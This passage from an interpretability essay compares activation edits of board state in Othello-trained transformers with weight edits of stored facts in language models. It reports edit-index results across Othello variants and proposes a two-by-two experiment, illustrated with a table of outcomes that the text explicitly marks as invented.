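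One model was trained on both standard Othello and a variant with disappearing discs. In the training data, long sequences that are legal in both games almost always come from standard Othello. On these sequences, a fifth-layer probe read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. The model had largely stopped tracking the variant's board, so there would be little representation of that board to edit.

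Two rule sets are far less varied than the text a general language model learns. Still, the results give no evidence that board edits work only in models that know a single game.

### Whether the predictions need the edited state

The last difference in the table concerns complete rules, and here one experiment holds almost everything else fixed. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same eight-layer transformer on standard Othello and three simpler versions. They used the same editors and the same metric throughout:

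edit index = (d_original − d_target) / (d_original + d_target)

Here d_original and d_target are the distances between the edited model's prediction and the correct predictions for the original and target boards. Brodjian and colleagues measure them only on squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal. A score of +1 means the prediction matches the target board, and −1 means it still matches the original. Moves that are legal on both boards do not raise the score, which removes the main weakness of the chess tests.

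Three editing methods each flipped one disc in each of 1,000 positions. The first moves the activations until the target board can be decoded from them with a linear probe. The second changes the activations in small steps guided by a non-linear probe. The third uses a network, called an inverse map, to turn a board directly into an activation vector that replaces the model's own.

| Othello rules | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
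|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Discs go next to one's own, captures flip discs | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Discs go next to one's own, no flips | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Linear probes read the board well in all four versions, and perfectly in the last. Every version is a closed game with complete rules, yet the edits range from success to total failure, so complete rules alone don't make a state editable.

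Whether an edit works seems to depend on whether the model needs a separate record of the state to predict moves. In the last version, each square always receives the same colour of disc, so the model can predict perfectly without tracking colour. The training games also include no examples of what should happen if a disc has the wrong colour. Editing the colour has no effect because the moves don't depend on it.

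In the third version, legal moves do depend on colour. The inverse map failed when Brodjian and colleagues fitted it to positions from the whole game, but scored +0.86 when they fitted it only to positions at the move they were editing. The model could therefore respond to a changed disc, and the other editing methods had failed to find the right change. The low scores came from the method, since the metric and the model stayed the same.

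The team found a sharper contrast in Rayworld, an artificial scene in which the model predicts the movement of two discs from a row of light readings. When they edited one disc's position, the probe-based edits scored −0.10 and −0.16, but the inverse map scored +0.59 on the same model. Brodjian and colleagues think the inverse map succeeded by writing a rough version of the next frame into the activations. If so, an edit can score well by writing the output almost directly, as MEGA may do with facts, without changing any underlying record of the scene.

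The Othello variants also suggest an explanation for poor ripple effects. A language model may store "the Space Needle is in the United States" separately from "the Space Needle is in Seattle". If it answers questions about the country from the first fact, editing the second will not change its answer, however well the edit works. This is an inference from game models, but separate storage would produce the pattern that RippleEdits finds, in which edits reliably change the target fact but do not reliably change its consequences.

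### A two-by-two experiment

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing both weight edits and activation edits in game models and in language models. Within each model, the two edits should make the same change at the same place, to isolate the effect of editing weights rather than activations.

| | Game model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | Add a vector for the changed square to one middle layer's output | Add v\* − Wk\* to one layer's output at the subject's last token |
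| Weight edit | Rewrite that layer so that this transcript's key returns the usual output plus the same vector | Use ROME |

The game column would use single-layer edits, which worked almost as well for Karvonen as multi-layer edits when he chose the layer well. Researchers should also use the same method to find the vectors in both columns, because optimising a vector for the new answer, as ROME does, could itself affect how well the edit carries over to its consequences.

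Researchers would then run the same rewording, consequence and locality tests on all four cells immediately after the edit. The consequence test would use only cases where the original and edited states require different outputs.

For rewording and consequences, researchers would report how much each edit raises the score above the baseline. A game model's ceiling would be its score on a real transcript that reaches the target board, and a language model's would be its score when the prompt states the new fact. Researchers should try the same number of settings in each cell and choose among them using cases separate from the test cases.

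Call the gains on the consequence test G_A and G_W for activation and weight edits in the game model, and L_A and L_W in the language model. The gap between the two usual combinations is G_A − L_W, and it splits exactly into two parts:

method part = ½[(G_A − G_W) + (L_A − L_W)]

domain part = ½[(G_A − L_A) + (G_W − L_W)]

The method part of the gap is the average advantage of activation edits over weight edits, and the domain part is the average advantage of games over language. The metric part is the gap on each field's own tests minus the gap on the common test (G_A − L_W).

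**The numbers in the next table are invented.** In this example, board edits score 85% on their own field's test and fact edits score 25% on theirs, a gap of 60 points. The first four numeric columns show possible gains on the common test, in per cent, and the last three show how the 60 points would divide.

| Invented outcome | G_A | G_W | L_A | L_W | Metric part | Method part | Domain part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
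| The metric explains most of the gap | 30 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 55 | 2 | 3 |
| The method explains most of it | 80 | 30 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| The domain explains most of it | 80 | 75 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| All three contribute | 70 | 40 | 45 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Only activation edits to games work | 80 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The second, third and fifth outcomes have the same G_A and L_W, so only the other two scores can distinguish them. The fifth outcome also shows why researchers should publish all four scores. Its method and domain parts are equal, which suggests two independent advantages, but the score is higher only when activation edits are used in game models.

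ROME's equation gives a reason to expect that the editing method explains little of the gap on consequence questions that name the subject, because weight edits and activation edits make nearly the same change there. The two methods should differ more on locality, because weight edits can also affect other subjects and other transcripts.

The part of the gap attributed to the metric depends on which common test researchers choose. A lenient test that accepts any answer except the old one would raise the language models' scores and could make the remaining gap look small. Running the experiment with both a lenient and a strict test would show how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

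The domain part still combines three differences: where the edited item comes from, how large and general the model is, and how completely rules determine the consequences. A third column could help separate them by testing edits to a situation described in text, such as the location of Anna's key. If those edits did nearly as well as board edits, a general language model would evidently not be an obstacle, and the storage of facts in the weights would be a more likely cause. If they did as badly as edits to stored facts, the more likely cause would be the model or the lack of complete rules.
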